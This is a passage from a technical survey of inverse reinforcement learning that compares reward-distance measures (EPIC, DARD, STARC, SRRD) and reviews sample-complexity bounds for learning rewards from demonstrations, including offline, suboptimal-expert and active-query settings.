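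1. Canonicalise both rewards with a linear function that changes them only by shaping and S′-redistribution, and that gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only in these ways.
2. Normalise each result by dividing it by its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two normalised rewards.

The evaluator can choose which norm measures size and distance. The L1 norm adds up absolute values, the L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of squares, and the L∞ norm takes the largest absolute value.

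For the first step, *STARC* proposes Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

c(R)(s,a,s′) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

The next state S′ is drawn from the environment's dynamics, and V(s) is the expected return under R from starting in s and following a fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. The result is how much more return an agent expects if it takes action a once and then follows the fixed policy than if it follows that policy from the start.

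Averaging over S′ removes S′-redistribution because redistribution doesn't change any action's expected reward. Shaping cancels because it lowers V(s) by Φ(s). In the two-state task, with a policy that picks the next state at random, V is 5 in both states under the true reward, and 5 and 15 under the shaped one. Under both rewards, VAL gives −0.5 for choosing s0 and 0.5 for choosing s1.

For the flawed reward, VAL gives the same values as EPIC's canonical form, because either state can follow either state in this task. With L2 norms for both size and distance, the STARC distance between the flawed reward and the true one is 0.60. This is twice the EPIC distance, because this STARC distance ranges from 0 to 2 and EPIC's from 0 to 1.

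A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way in the chosen environment. Most of the independent ways to change a reward function don't affect this ranking. The drone's reward R(s,a,s′) has 400 × 5 × 400 = 800,000 values, but its canonical forms vary in only 400 × 4 = 1,600 independent ways.

DARD's transformation doesn't meet STARC's definition of a canonical form. Its last term depends on both s and s′ in a way that a shaping term can't, so the transformed reward may not rank policies in the same order as the original. *STARC* also gives an example in which DARD assigns a nonzero distance to two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions. But the evaluator in that example compares the rewards directly on impossible transitions, which Wulfe and colleagues avoid by recording transitions from a policy.

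### Soundness and completeness

*STARC* sets two standards for a distance. Let G(π) be a policy's expected true return and Ĝ(π) its expected return under the learned reward. Suppose an agent switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂, and the learned reward rates π₂ at least as high, so Ĝ(π₂) ≥ Ĝ(π₁). A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for any two rewards and any switch of this kind,

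G(π₁) − G(π₂) ≤ U × (max G − min G) × d(R, R̂).

The difference max G − min G is the gap between the best and worst true returns any policy can get. Soundness therefore means that a small distance guarantees a small loss relative to this gap. The guarantee covers every switch, including one between two mediocre policies, while EPIC's original theorem covers only the optimal policies.

A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, at least one such switch loses L × (max G − min G) × d(R, R̂) or more. Two rewards under which all policies tie must also have a distance of 0. Completeness means that a large distance always reflects a possible loss.

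The flawed reward shows why it matters to consider all switches between policies. Under this reward, always choosing s1 has a return of 4.6, and so does a policy that always leaves s1 and moves from s0 to s1 about 78% of the time. Switching from the first policy to the second doesn't lower the learned return, but it lowers the true return from 10 to 4.6. This loss of 5.4 is larger than the regret of 4.7 of the policy that is optimal for the flawed reward.

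*STARC* proves that all STARC metrics are sound and complete in environments with finitely many states and actions. The soundness proof first shows that if two normalised rewards differ by at most δ on every transition, any policy's returns under them differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). Switching policies without lowering the return under one reward can therefore lower the return under the other by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). The proof then converts this bound into the units of the true reward.

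The proof of completeness is geometric. We can describe a policy by its expected discounted number of visits to each transition. Its return is then the sum over transitions of the number of visits times the reward, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of visit counts along which returns increase. If the learned and true rewards have different directions, there are two policies with the same return under the learned reward but different returns under the true reward. The larger the angle between the directions, the larger this difference can be.

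Any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors. Let W be the largest loss in true return from switching policies without lowering the learned return, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst true returns. If d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete, then L₁d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂d₂ for some positive constants L₁ and U₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping d₁ and d₂ gives the bound in the other direction.

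*STARC* concludes that no other distance should improve substantially on STARC metrics. That is true of the form of the guarantee, but the constant factors can matter a lot in practice, and the theorem doesn't give their size for a particular environment. Two distances can both satisfy the theorem and still rank a set of learned rewards differently.

### How closely the distances track regret

*STARC* compares 223 distances on 192 small random environments, each with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95. Each action can lead to about five states. For each environment, the researchers generated 16 pairs of random rewards and compared the first reward in each pair with 16 rewards that move step by step toward the second, for 49,152 comparisons in all. They did this because two random rewards are almost always nearly unrelated, and the test also needed similar rewards.

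For each pair of rewards, they found the optimal policy for each reward and measured how much return it loses under the other reward, as a share of the range of possible returns. They then correlated the average of the two losses with each distance. The table shows this correlation for different canonical forms. In the middle column, the L2 norms weight each transition by its probability, which removes impossible transitions from the final comparison.

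| Canonical form | L2 norms | Weighted L2 norms | Best combination of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over S′ | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 |

With ordinary L2 norms, VAL is clearly better than EPIC and DARD. Its highest correlation, 0.873, uses L1 norms for both size and distance. But much of VAL's advantage disappears with weighted norms, which shrink DARD's gap to VAL from 0.074 to 0.025. Weighted norms are closer to how people use EPIC and DARD, because transitions recorded from a policy are always possible. The highest correlation overall, 0.876, comes from a distance that isn't a STARC metric because it doesn't remove S′-redistribution.

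VAL's more convincing advantage is that it is less sensitive to the choice of norms. As long as the evaluator normalises the rewards, VAL's correlations range from 0.71 to 0.87, while those of EPIC's canonical form can fall as low as 0.05 with an unsuitable combination of norms. All these versions of VAL are sound and complete, though, so the range still shows how much the constant factors matter.

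The study measures regret only in the environment that VAL uses to compute the canonical form, so it doesn't test whether EPIC predicts regret when the dynamics change. The rewards were also random tables, whereas the errors of a learned reward tend to concentrate where it had little data.

On continuous tasks, an evaluator has to estimate VAL. *STARC* suggests training a neural network to predict V for a fixed policy, then sampling transitions. With a fixed policy, the evaluator doesn't have to search for a good one. The paper tests this on Reacher with L2 norms and four hand-written rewards.

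| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped version | 0.90 | 0 |
| Second, less important target added | 1.26 | small |
| Random | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
| Negative | 1.71 | 2 |

The order is right, but an equivalent reward gets an estimate of 0.90, almost halfway up the scale. *STARC* attributes this to noise, which can't average out because every error adds to the distance. For shaped rewards, EPIC and DARD avoid this problem because their sampled averages cancel the shaping directly. An evaluator who gets a VAL estimate of 0.90 for a learned reward can't tell whether the reward is perfect or seriously wrong. The estimate is useful only when compared with estimates for other rewards in the same task.

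### When most rewards are missing

EPIC can fail to remove all of the shaping if the evaluator has only a dataset of recorded rewards, which can lack most of the transitions EPIC needs. On a 10 by 10 grid, EPIC's averages use at least 10,000 transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can record fewer than 400 of them.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* measures how missing transitions affect EPIC's canonical form in a simulation with eight states. The underlying reward is 1 everywhere, and each of 1,000 trials adds a different random shaping. A correct canonical form would give a given transition the same value in every trial. EPIC's does so when the dataset is complete, but the standard deviation of that value across trials rises to 2.84 when a third of the transitions are missing and to 7.36 when 77% are missing, even though the potentials never exceed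 20 in magnitude.

The paper's solution is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). Its canonical form starts with four terms much like DARD's:

R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S₁) − R(s,A,S₂) − γR(S₃,A,S₄)].

S₁ stands for states that follow s′, and S₂ for states that follow s. S₃ stands for all the states in which recorded transitions start, and S₄ for the states that follow them. The last term thus reflects the whole dataset, as in EPIC, while DARD's looks only at the neighbourhood of s and s′. But these four terms leave behind the potentials of S₁, S₂, S₃ and S₄, so SRRD adds four more to remove them:

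E[γ²R(S₁,A,S₅) − γR(S₂,A,S₆) + γR(S₃,A,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,A,S₅)],

where S₅ follows S₁ and S₆ follows S₂. Each new term cancels one of the leftover potentials, and the potentials of S₅ and S₆ cancel each other out.

Six of the eight terms use only pairs of states in which the second can follow the first, so the dataset is likely to contain them. The other two, from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅, can include pairs that no agent could record. But they also include all the pairs from S₂ to S₆ and from S₁ to S₅, so the dataset normally contains some of the rewards they need. The paper's theoretical comparison with EPIC and DARD assumes that the dataset contains almost all the transitions needed for the first six terms, which may not hold if the dataset is very small.

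The paper tests SRRD in seven domains: a grid, Bouncing Balls, a drone combat simulation, robot manipulation, the video games Montezuma's Revenge and StarCraft II, and hospital records. In one experiment, the researchers use IRL to infer rewards from the behaviour of different agents, then identify the agent behind each reward by finding the most similar rewards in a labelled set. They report that SRRD gives smaller distances between rewards from the same agent, and larger distances between rewards from different agents, than EPIC and DARD do.

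This is a reasonable test for classifying behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that a learned reward is correct, because an IRL method can repeat the same mistake each time it learns from the same agent and still produce similar rewards. SRRD also solves a problem that control benchmarks rarely have, since their true and learned rewards are both programs that an evaluator can run on any transition.

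The paper avoids STARC's approach because estimating V takes much more computation than sampling rewards, and can take about as much as learning a policy. SRRD doesn't need V, but with the usual sampling method its computation grows as fast as DARD's. To compare N transitions using M samples for the averages, SRRD and DARD need on the order of N × M² reward values, while EPIC needs on the order of N × M or M², whichever is larger.

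### The dispute over EPIC's guarantee

*STARC* proves that EPIC is neither sound nor complete. The two-state task shows why it isn't sound. If we add 100 to both the true reward and its negative for the impossible transition in which the agent chooses to leave s1 but stays there, the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders. But the 100 dominates both canonical forms, so the EPIC distance between the rewards is only about 0.02.

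This is consistent with EPIC's limit on regret, which *STARC* extends to any switch between two policies, under any dynamics. That limit is proportional to the size of the true reward, including its values for impossible transitions, so the added 100 makes it too loose to be useful here. Soundness instead compares the loss with the gap between the best and worst returns. *STARC* argues that this is the comparison that matters, since a loss of 1 is serious if the best and worst returns differ by only slightly more than 1.

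EPIC, however, is meant to cover any dynamics, including those that make those transitions possible. Suppose the exit from s1 jams, so that an agent that tries to leave stays there and receives about 100 each time under both rewards. The best policy under both is then to go to s1 and keep trying to leave. EPIC correctly rates the two rewards as similar in this environment, while a STARC metric computed before the exit jammed would have given them the maximum distance.

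No distance that ignores the dynamics can be right in both environments. As we replace the 100 with larger numbers, the disagreement between the two rewards becomes negligible in the jammed environment but remains total in the original one, so a complete distance would have to shrink towards zero in the jammed environment, while a sound distance would have to stay large in the original.

This argument doesn't justify EPIC's lack of completeness, because *STARC* gives an example that holds under all dynamics. Suppose two rewards are zero except for one action in one cell. For that action, the first reward is 1 if the drone stays in the cell and 0.1 if it moves to the next one, and the second is the reverse. Whatever the dynamics, the only way to earn either reward is to take that action in that cell, so both rank policies the same way. Yet the EPIC distance between them is positive.

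The best choice depends on whether the evaluator knows the dynamics of the environment where people will use the reward. If so, they can compute a STARC metric with those dynamics, as *STARC* recommends. A distance computed only in the training environment can be 0 for a reward that fails elsewhere, as happened with the learned reward that led the agent to keep choosing s0 after the exit jammed. If the new dynamics are unknown, EPIC's broader guarantee is more relevant. But EPIC then relies on the learned reward's values for transitions that were impossible during training, and the Bouncing Balls results show that these values can be unreliable.

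| Distance | What it assumes | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | The learned reward's values are meaningful even for impossible transitions | Reward values for any transition; a coverage distribution | An upper limit on regret under any dynamics, relative to the size of the true reward; no lower limit |
| DARD | The dynamics stay the same; neighbouring transitions have distinct rewards | Reward values for any transition; a coverage distribution; a transition model | Distance 0 for rewards that differ by scaling and shaping; no proven limit on regret |
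| STARC with VAL | The evaluator knows which environment matters; finitely many states and actions for the proofs | Sampled transitions from that environment; an estimate of V for each reward | Upper and lower limits on the worst loss in that environment, as a share of the range of returns |
| SRRD | The dataset contains most of the transitions that can follow one another | Recorded transitions with their rewards | Distance 0 for rewards that differ by scaling and shaping if no required values are missing; an upper limit on regret |

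## What counts as a sample, and how many are needed

A distance between rewards measures how good a learned reward is, but not how much data the algorithm needed to learn it. Papers often call a method sample-efficient, but the word "sample" can refer to several quantities.

### Six costs

| Cost | One unit |
|---|---|
| Expert trajectories | One episode demonstrated by the expert |
| Expert state-action pairs | One recorded state and the expert's action there |
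| Environment steps | One action by the learner, starting from wherever its last action left it |
| Simulator queries | One next state, drawn for a state and action that the learner chooses freely |
| Questions to a person | One comparison of two segments, or one request for a demonstration |
| Computing time | One processor-hour |

Environment steps are more restrictive than simulator queries. A real drone allows only environment steps, so it has to fly to the eye of a storm before it can learn how the wind behaves there. A query can place a simulated drone there directly. Theorists call a simulator that accepts such queries a generative model.

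A method can need few samples of one kind and many of another. Behavioural cloning needs no environment steps but may need many demonstrations. GAIL and AIRL can often learn from a few demonstrated trajectories because they also train in the simulator, sometimes for millions of steps. In McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment, the number of environment steps varied eightfold while the amount of judging stayed the same.

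Computation can take more time than collecting samples, even on a small grid. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) use a learner that queries an expert for one action at a time in a 10 by 10 gridworld. The learner takes no environment steps because the dynamics are known, but it recomputes its posterior over rewards after every answer, which takes about 5 minutes on one processor thread. A person could answer its 150 queries quickly, but the computation would take about 12 hours.

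The size of a demonstration dataset is ambiguous if the researcher subsamples it, which means keeping only some of the recorded state-action pairs. Suppose an expert produces ten trajectories of 1,000 steps each and the researcher keeps every twentieth pair. The dataset then contains 500 pairs, but the expert took 10,000 steps to produce them. A paper could give the size of this dataset as 10 trajectories, 500 pairs or 10,000 steps.

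Subsampling also makes each pair more informative. Neighbouring states are nearly identical, so 50 pairs spread over an episode cover more varied situations than 50 consecutive ones. Ho and Ermon's trajectories had about 50 pairs each, so their trajectory counts aren't comparable with counts of whole 1,000-step episodes.

### Estimating every reward that fits

To prove how many samples IRL needs, theorists first have to decide what the learner should estimate. Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, so theorists often have the learner estimate the whole set of rewards that fit, called the feasible set.

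Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. A reward has one value between −1 and 1 for each state, action and time step h. It is feasible exactly when we can write it as

r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − c_h(s,a),

where V is a function of the state and time step that is zero after the last step. The penalty c is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for all others. The V terms are a form of shaping. To work out the set, the learner therefore needs to know the dynamics, which determine the expectation, and which actions the expert takes. It doesn't matter how often the expert takes them.

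Each sample is a simulator query. The learner picks a state, an action and a time step, and observes a random next state and the expert's action in the chosen state. It estimates the dynamics and the expert's policy by counting, then returns the feasible set of this estimated task.

The score is the Hausdorff distance between the true set 𝓡 and the estimated set 𝓡̂:

D(𝓡, 𝓡̂) = max{ sup_{r∈𝓡} inf_{r̂∈𝓡̂} d(r, r̂), sup_{r̂∈𝓡̂} inf_{r∈𝓡} d(r, r̂) }.

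Here d(r, r̂) is the largest absolute difference between the two rewards at any state, action and time step. The first term is the largest distance from any true reward to its closest estimated reward. The second is the same quantity with the true and estimated rewards swapped.

Both directions are necessary. A learner could return only the zero reward, which is always feasible. Its answer would be correct but would miss nearly all the other feasible rewards. The first term penalises this, because a reward of 1 everywhere is also feasible and its distance from the zero reward is 1. The second term penalises a learner that returns every possible reward.

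Skalse and Abate's objection to comparing raw reward values is weaker here, because the feasible set already contains the shaped versions of each reward that stay between −1 and 1. A good estimate of the set therefore contains a close match for each of these shaped rewards.

The learner must satisfy

P(D(𝓡, 𝓡̂) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

This "probably approximately correct" (PAC) requirement means that the estimate must be within ε of the true set with probability at least 1 − δ. Metelli and colleagues show that accuracy ε in reward values implies an error in return of order Hε, if we train on the estimated reward that matches the true one. But the learner doesn't know which one that is. Even with a perfect estimate of the set, it could choose the zero reward, and an agent trained on that reward would learn nothing.

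### The lower bound

Metelli and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm that meets this requirement, there is a task on which the expected number of queries is at least of order

(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S).

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| SAH | The dynamics can differ for every state, action and time step, so the learner has to sample each combination |
| H²/ε² | An error in the dynamics can affect value over all the remaining steps, so the probabilities must be accurate to about ε/H, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the error |
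| log(1/δ) | The probability of a misleading set of samples falls exponentially as the set grows |
| S in the brackets | The learner has to estimate a whole distribution over next states |

If the dynamics are the same at every time step, the learner can pool samples from different steps, and H³ becomes H².

The proof uses two kinds of difficult task. In one, every action leads to either of two states with equal probability, except for a single action that is slightly more likely to lead to one state than the other. The learner has to find this action among the A actions, which gives the log(1/δ) term.

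The other kind of task gives the extra S. The expert's action leads to many next states with equal probability, while each alternative makes some of them slightly more likely and others slightly less. The number of possible patterns of these shifts grows exponentially with S. With a single reward, V would be fixed and the learner would only have to estimate its average over the next states. But the feasible set contains rewards for many different V, including one that is high exactly where the learner has overestimated the probabilities and low where it has underestimated them.

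For S = 100, A = 4, H = 20 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives

8,000 × 400 × (3.0 + 100)/ε² ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸/ε².

The 100 in the brackets affects the total far more than the 3. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the total by only about 4%, while doubling the number of states almost quadruples it and doubling the horizon multiplies it by 8.

This number shows how the requirement scales and isn't a literal minimum. The theorem has small constants in front of each term and covers only δ up to 1/32. With those constants and δ = 0.03, the proven minimum is about 6.8 × 10⁴/ε², or 6.8 million queries for ε = 0.1.

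These queries are needed to learn the dynamics. The theorem holds even if the learner already knows the expert's policy, so it doesn't imply that anyone must provide millions of demonstrations.

### Sampling everything equally

A very simple algorithm, US-IRL, matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. In each round, it makes one query for every combination of state, action and time step, which is 8,000 queries in the example. It then updates its estimates and computes an error bound for each combination, proportional to

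(H − h + 1) × √(β/n),

where n is the number of samples for that combination and β grows roughly in proportion to S, with logarithmic factors. The algorithm stops when the largest error bound is at most ε.

The two bounds match only in how they grow. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, the theorem guarantees that US-IRL stops within about 3 × 10¹² queries, more than 400,000 times the proven minimum. The number of queries the hardest task actually requires could be anywhere in between. Both bounds concern the worst case, so an algorithm that chooses its queries more carefully may need far fewer on an ordinary task.

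The guarantee can fail if we restrict the rewards, for example by letting them depend only on the state. Suppose the expert's action leads to state X with probability 0.51 and otherwise to state Y, while the alternative leads to each with probability 0.5. The expert's choice then implies that X is worth at least as much as Y, but a learner that estimates the 0.51 as 0.49 will conclude the opposite. The reward that gives 1 for X and −1 for Y is then 1 away from the nearest reward in the estimated set, even though the estimated probability is off by only 0.02.

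The same problem occurs however close the true probability is to 0.5, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every such task. If rewards can also depend on the action, the learner can fix the mismatch with a small change to the reward for the expert's action. Metelli and colleagues give a similar example, and another for rewards that must be the same at every time step. Many IRL methods restrict rewards in one or both of these ways.

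In an earlier paper, *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) consider state-only rewards and avoid near-ties by assuming that some reward makes the expert's action better than every alternative by at least a margin β. The learner only has to find one reward that produces the expert's policy. They prove a lower bound of order n log n samples for large n, where n is the number of states. With 100 states, their formula gives only about 47 samples, far below the bound for the whole feasible set, mostly because finding one reward is much easier.

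They also tested five IRL methods on a problem with 7 states, 7 actions and a margin of about 0.0032. A version of their formula that accounts for the margin gives a minimum of about 370 samples. With sample counts near or below this minimum, each method found a suitable reward less than half the time, and the methods improved only well above it.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In the offline setting, the learner has recorded trajectories and can't collect more, and even more data of the same kind may never be enough. If no recorded flight came near the storm's eye, for example, the learner doesn't know how the wind behaves there. It then can't tell whether a reward function that gives a high reward for reaching a cell near the eye is feasible, because that reward might make the expert's route a mistake, or the wind might make the cell impossible to reach.

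Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, respond by changing what the learner has to estimate. They require the expert's policy only to maximise expected return from the start, rather than to be optimal in every state, including those it never reaches. The learner then estimates a subset and a superset of the feasible set. The subset contains the rewards that are feasible whatever the unseen dynamics are, and the superset contains those that could be feasible. The reward for flying near the eye belongs only to the superset.

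Their algorithm PIRLO estimates both sets cautiously, so that with high probability the smaller estimate contains only feasible rewards and the larger one contains all of them. It needs more samples than IRLO, the version without this guarantee. The smaller set is never empty, since a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others is always feasible. But that reward function only rewards copying the expert, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the learner has found anything useful about the expert's goal.

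### Adding imperfect experts

Demonstrations from less skilled experts can narrow the feasible set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) assumes that the learner also knows an upper limit on how much lower each of these experts' return is than the best expert's. Suppose the best expert chooses action 1 in some state and another expert, whose return is at most 0.1 lower, chooses action 2. If both actions lead to the same next state, the reward for action 1 must be 0 to 0.1 higher than for action 2. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best expert's choice alone would allow any difference up to 1. An imperfect expert therefore helps most if it behaves differently from the best one but does almost as well.

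The additional information requires additional samples. For a discount γ, estimating the feasible set takes at least of order

(SA/(ε²(1 − γ)²)) × (log(1/δ) + S)

queries, with or without the imperfect experts. A second lower bound applies when they are present:

q²S log(1/δ)/(ε²π_min),

where π_min reflects how rarely an imperfect expert takes one of its actions, and q is the largest loss limit divided by π_min. This bound requires q to be below 1. If an expert takes an action only 1% of the time, the learner needs many observations to estimate that probability. For a deterministic expert, one observation per state is enough.

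With S = 100, A = 4, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and π_min = 0.01, the first formula gives about 4.1 million/ε² and the second at most about 30,000/ε². Poiani and colleagues explain that the second can be read as a number of demonstrations from each imperfect expert, while the first comes mostly from learning the dynamics. The second requirement may still be harder to meet, because a simulator can answer a million queries much more easily than a person can make 30,000 choices.

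Uniform sampling matches the two bounds up to logarithmic factors when q is at most 1. The theory doesn't explain where the loss limits come from. On a benchmark, the evaluator can calculate them from the true reward, but for human experts, someone would have to estimate them.

### Checking one reward at a time

Bounds that grow with the number of states S are useless when S is very large. A common remedy is to assume a linear MDP, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in d known features. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that this assumption isn't enough for learning the feasible set. The number of expert samples must still grow at least in proportion to S, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can ask for its action in any state. If the learner already knows the expert's policy, the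 number of samples needed no longer depends on S.

They therefore replace the feasible set with a score for individual rewards, which they call (non)compatibility:

C(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r),

where J*(r) is the highest expected return under r and J_E(r) is the expert's expected return under r. The score is 0 for every feasible reward and small for rewards that make the expert nearly optimal.

The paper's example is an expert who chooses between a muffin, a cake and a vegetable soup, and takes the muffin.

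| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | C(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Nearly right | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Reversed | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong about cake and soup | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes both the nearly right reward and the reversed one, while C(r) shows that the nearly right one fits much better. But the last reward gets the same score as the nearly right one, even though the expert hates soup and likes cake. The demonstrations contain no information about how the expert ranks soup against cake, because the expert only ever takes the muffin.

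The score also depends on the reward's scale. Dividing the reversed reward by 1,000 lowers its score to 0.002, which looks better than the nearly right reward's 0.01. A reward of zero everywhere gets a perfect score. Compatibility can't replace regret on a benchmark because it measures the expert's loss under the learned reward, not the learner's loss under the true one.

The algorithm CATY-IRL first explores the environment without using the demonstrations. Then, to estimate C(r) for a given reward, it estimates J_E from the demonstrations and J* by planning with the exploration data, and takes the difference. It accepts the reward if this difference is below a threshold. The PAC requirement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates of C(r) are within ε of the true values for all the rewards under consideration at once. When this holds and the threshold is ε, the algorithm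 accepts every feasible reward, and every reward it accepts has a true C(r) of at most 2ε.

Lazzati and colleagues give separate upper bounds for demonstrations and exploration, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Task | Expert trajectories | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, any reward | (H³SA/ε²) log(1/δ) | (H³SA/ε²)(S + log(1/δ)) |
| Finite, a few given rewards | (H³SA/ε²) log(1/δ) | (H³SA/ε²) log(1/δ) |
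| Linear MDP | (H³d/ε²) log(1/δ) | (H⁵d/ε²)(d + log(1/δ)) |

Checking only a few given rewards removes the extra factor of S, the number of states, because the learner no longer has to be accurate for every possible value function V. The exploration bounds for finite tasks provably can't be improved by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

For a linear MDP, neither the number of expert trajectories nor the number of exploration episodes depends on S. With d = 10, H = 20 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give about 240,000/ε² trajectories and 4.2 × 10⁸/ε² episodes. Here ε is an error in return, and returns can range from −20 to 20, so ε = 1 is a reasonable target. Even at ε = 1, the formula gives about 240,000 demonstrations, far more than anyone is likely to collect. Both figures are upper bounds, and typical tasks may take far fewer samples.

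### Choosing which demonstrations to request

If a person's time is the main constraint, the learner can save some of it by asking for the most useful demonstrations, which is called active IRL. Bajgar and colleagues study a Bayesian version, in which the learner chooses a starting state, the expert demonstrates from there, and the learner updates its posterior over rewards before choosing again. Each demonstration may be a whole trajectory or a single action. The expert is noisy in the usual way for Bayesian IRL, and the constant that scales Q, here called β, is known. A higher β means fewer mistakes.

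The best query depends on the goal. If the goal is to learn the reward itself, the query should reduce the entropy of the posterior over rewards, a measure of the remaining uncertainty. The acquisition rule Reward-EIG (expected information gain) picks the starting state from which a demonstration should reduce this entropy the most.

A learner can find a good policy without resolving uncertainty that doesn't affect its choices. If lava is known to be bad enough to avoid, the learner doesn't need to find out exactly how bad it is. However, choosing queries to reduce uncertainty about the current policy's regret can miss large mistakes. Suppose action 0 returns 0, and actions 1 and 2 return 50 and −100 in an unknown order. The learner chooses action 0, because the other two each have an expected return of −25. Its regret is 50 whichever order is correct, so there is no uncertainty about regret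 to reduce, and this rule gives the learner no reason to query the state.

The second rule, PAC-EIG, avoids this by comparing the learner's preferred action with each alternative separately. It puts each comparison into one of three categories, depending on whether the preferred action is at least as good as the alternative, worse by less than a small tolerance, or worse by more. It then picks the question that should give the most information about these categories. In the example, the learner doesn't know whether action 1 or action 2 is better, so it asks. A variant, νPAC-EIG, also weights each state by how often the learner's policy visits it.

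Bajgar and colleagues compare their rules for choosing questions with random questions and three earlier rules. A 2009 rule selects states to ask about where the learner is most uncertain about the expert's action probabilities. Action entropy selects states where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. ActiveVaR, from 2018, selects states where the learner's policy could plausibly have the highest regret.

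ActiveVaR can query a state whose regret comes mostly from a later choice. Suppose the two actions in state A give 2 and −2 and both lead to state B, where the actions give 10 and −10. The learner has no information about which action is which in either state. With γ = 0.9, the possible loss starting from A is 2 + 9 = 11, compared with 10 from B, so ActiveVaR queries A. If episodes start in either state with equal probability, the expected regret is 10.5. Learning the better action in A reduces it to 9.5, while learning the better action in B reduces it to 1.

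The researchers ran 150 questions in three types of gridworld, with 16 seeds for each. They measured the entropy of the posterior, the true regret of the learner's policy, and that policy's regret under rewards drawn from the posterior.

| Gridworld | Unknown rewards | Expert's β | Starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6, with a goal and a jail that the agent can't leave | Three types of obstacle | 4 | Any cell can be queried |
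| 10 by 10, random | Every cell | 4 | Two |
| 8 by 8, random | Every cell | 2 | All cells equally likely |

In the grid with the jail, both new rules led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs. With action entropy, the learner never learned anything useful because the rule selected the jail for every demonstration. All actions are equally good there, so the expert chooses among them at random and its actions stay as unpredictable as possible.

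In the 10 by 10 grid, νPAC-EIG reached zero true regret within 50 single-action questions. Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR reduced the posterior entropy about equally well, but both had higher regret. Plain PAC-EIG performed about as well as these two, so the improvement came from concentrating on the states that the policy visits. There were only two starting states, so much of the grid had little effect on regret.

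In the 8 by 8 grid, where episodes can start anywhere, the new rules did better than most earlier ones on both entropy and regret, but only about as well as ActiveVaR. So careful questioning helps, but the evidence that the new rules beat the best earlier one comes mainly from the grid with two starting states.

A learner with low posterior entropy is confident, but it may still be wrong. In these experiments, the learner was given the dynamics, the form of the expert's noise and the exact value of β, so its confidence was mostly justified. If the expert were a person, whose noise may not follow the model, the learner could become confident in a wrong reward. An evaluator could detect this error by calculating true regret, but only if they knew the true reward.

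Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected number of questions before PAC-EIG finds a policy with regret below ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the posterior:

4 log(3) A³(A − 1)⁴S² / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²).

For the 10 by 10 grid with five actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to about 9 × 10¹² questions. The weighted version of the rule met the same criterion with about 50 questions.

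This is partly because the bound has to allow for near-ties. If one action is better than another by only 0.01, an expert with β = 4 picks it about 51% of the time when choosing between the two, and it takes thousands of observations to distinguish this from a coin toss. The researchers don't claim the bound is tight. Its main use is to guarantee that PAC-EIG can't keep selecting useless queries forever, as action entropy did in the jail.

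### How far the bounds apply to neural networks

Neural-network methods such as AIRL mostly run on continuous tasks, where S is infinite and the bounds for finite tasks give no usable number. The linear MDP bounds don't depend on S, but they require features that are known in advance and describe the dynamics exactly, while a network has to learn its features. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are too strong for many real applications, and they don't test CATY-IRL in experiments.

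The bounds also cover the whole feasible set, or the compatibility of every candidate reward, whereas AIRL returns one reward. Metelli and colleagues leave open how a guarantee for the whole set relates to the single reward that a particular method would select from it. Finding one good reward may take much less data, as the gap between the 2021 and 2023 lower bounds suggests.

The bounds also don't cover failures of training. CATY-IRL's guarantee assumes that the learner can plan well with the data it has. Training a neural network can fail to find a good reward even when there is enough data to identify one, or succeed only with some seeds. More environment steps may then help train the policy even if they add little information about the reward.

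For neural networks, the reasons behind the bounds are more useful than their numerical values. For example, a network trained on a fixed dataset has the same problem with unseen dynamics as a tabular learner, and a larger network can't supply the missing transitions. But to find out how many demonstrations AIRL needs on a walking robot, researchers have to vary the number of demonstrations while keeping the number of environment steps fixed, then vary the steps while keeping the demonstrations fixed.

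## Comparisons on small discrete tasks

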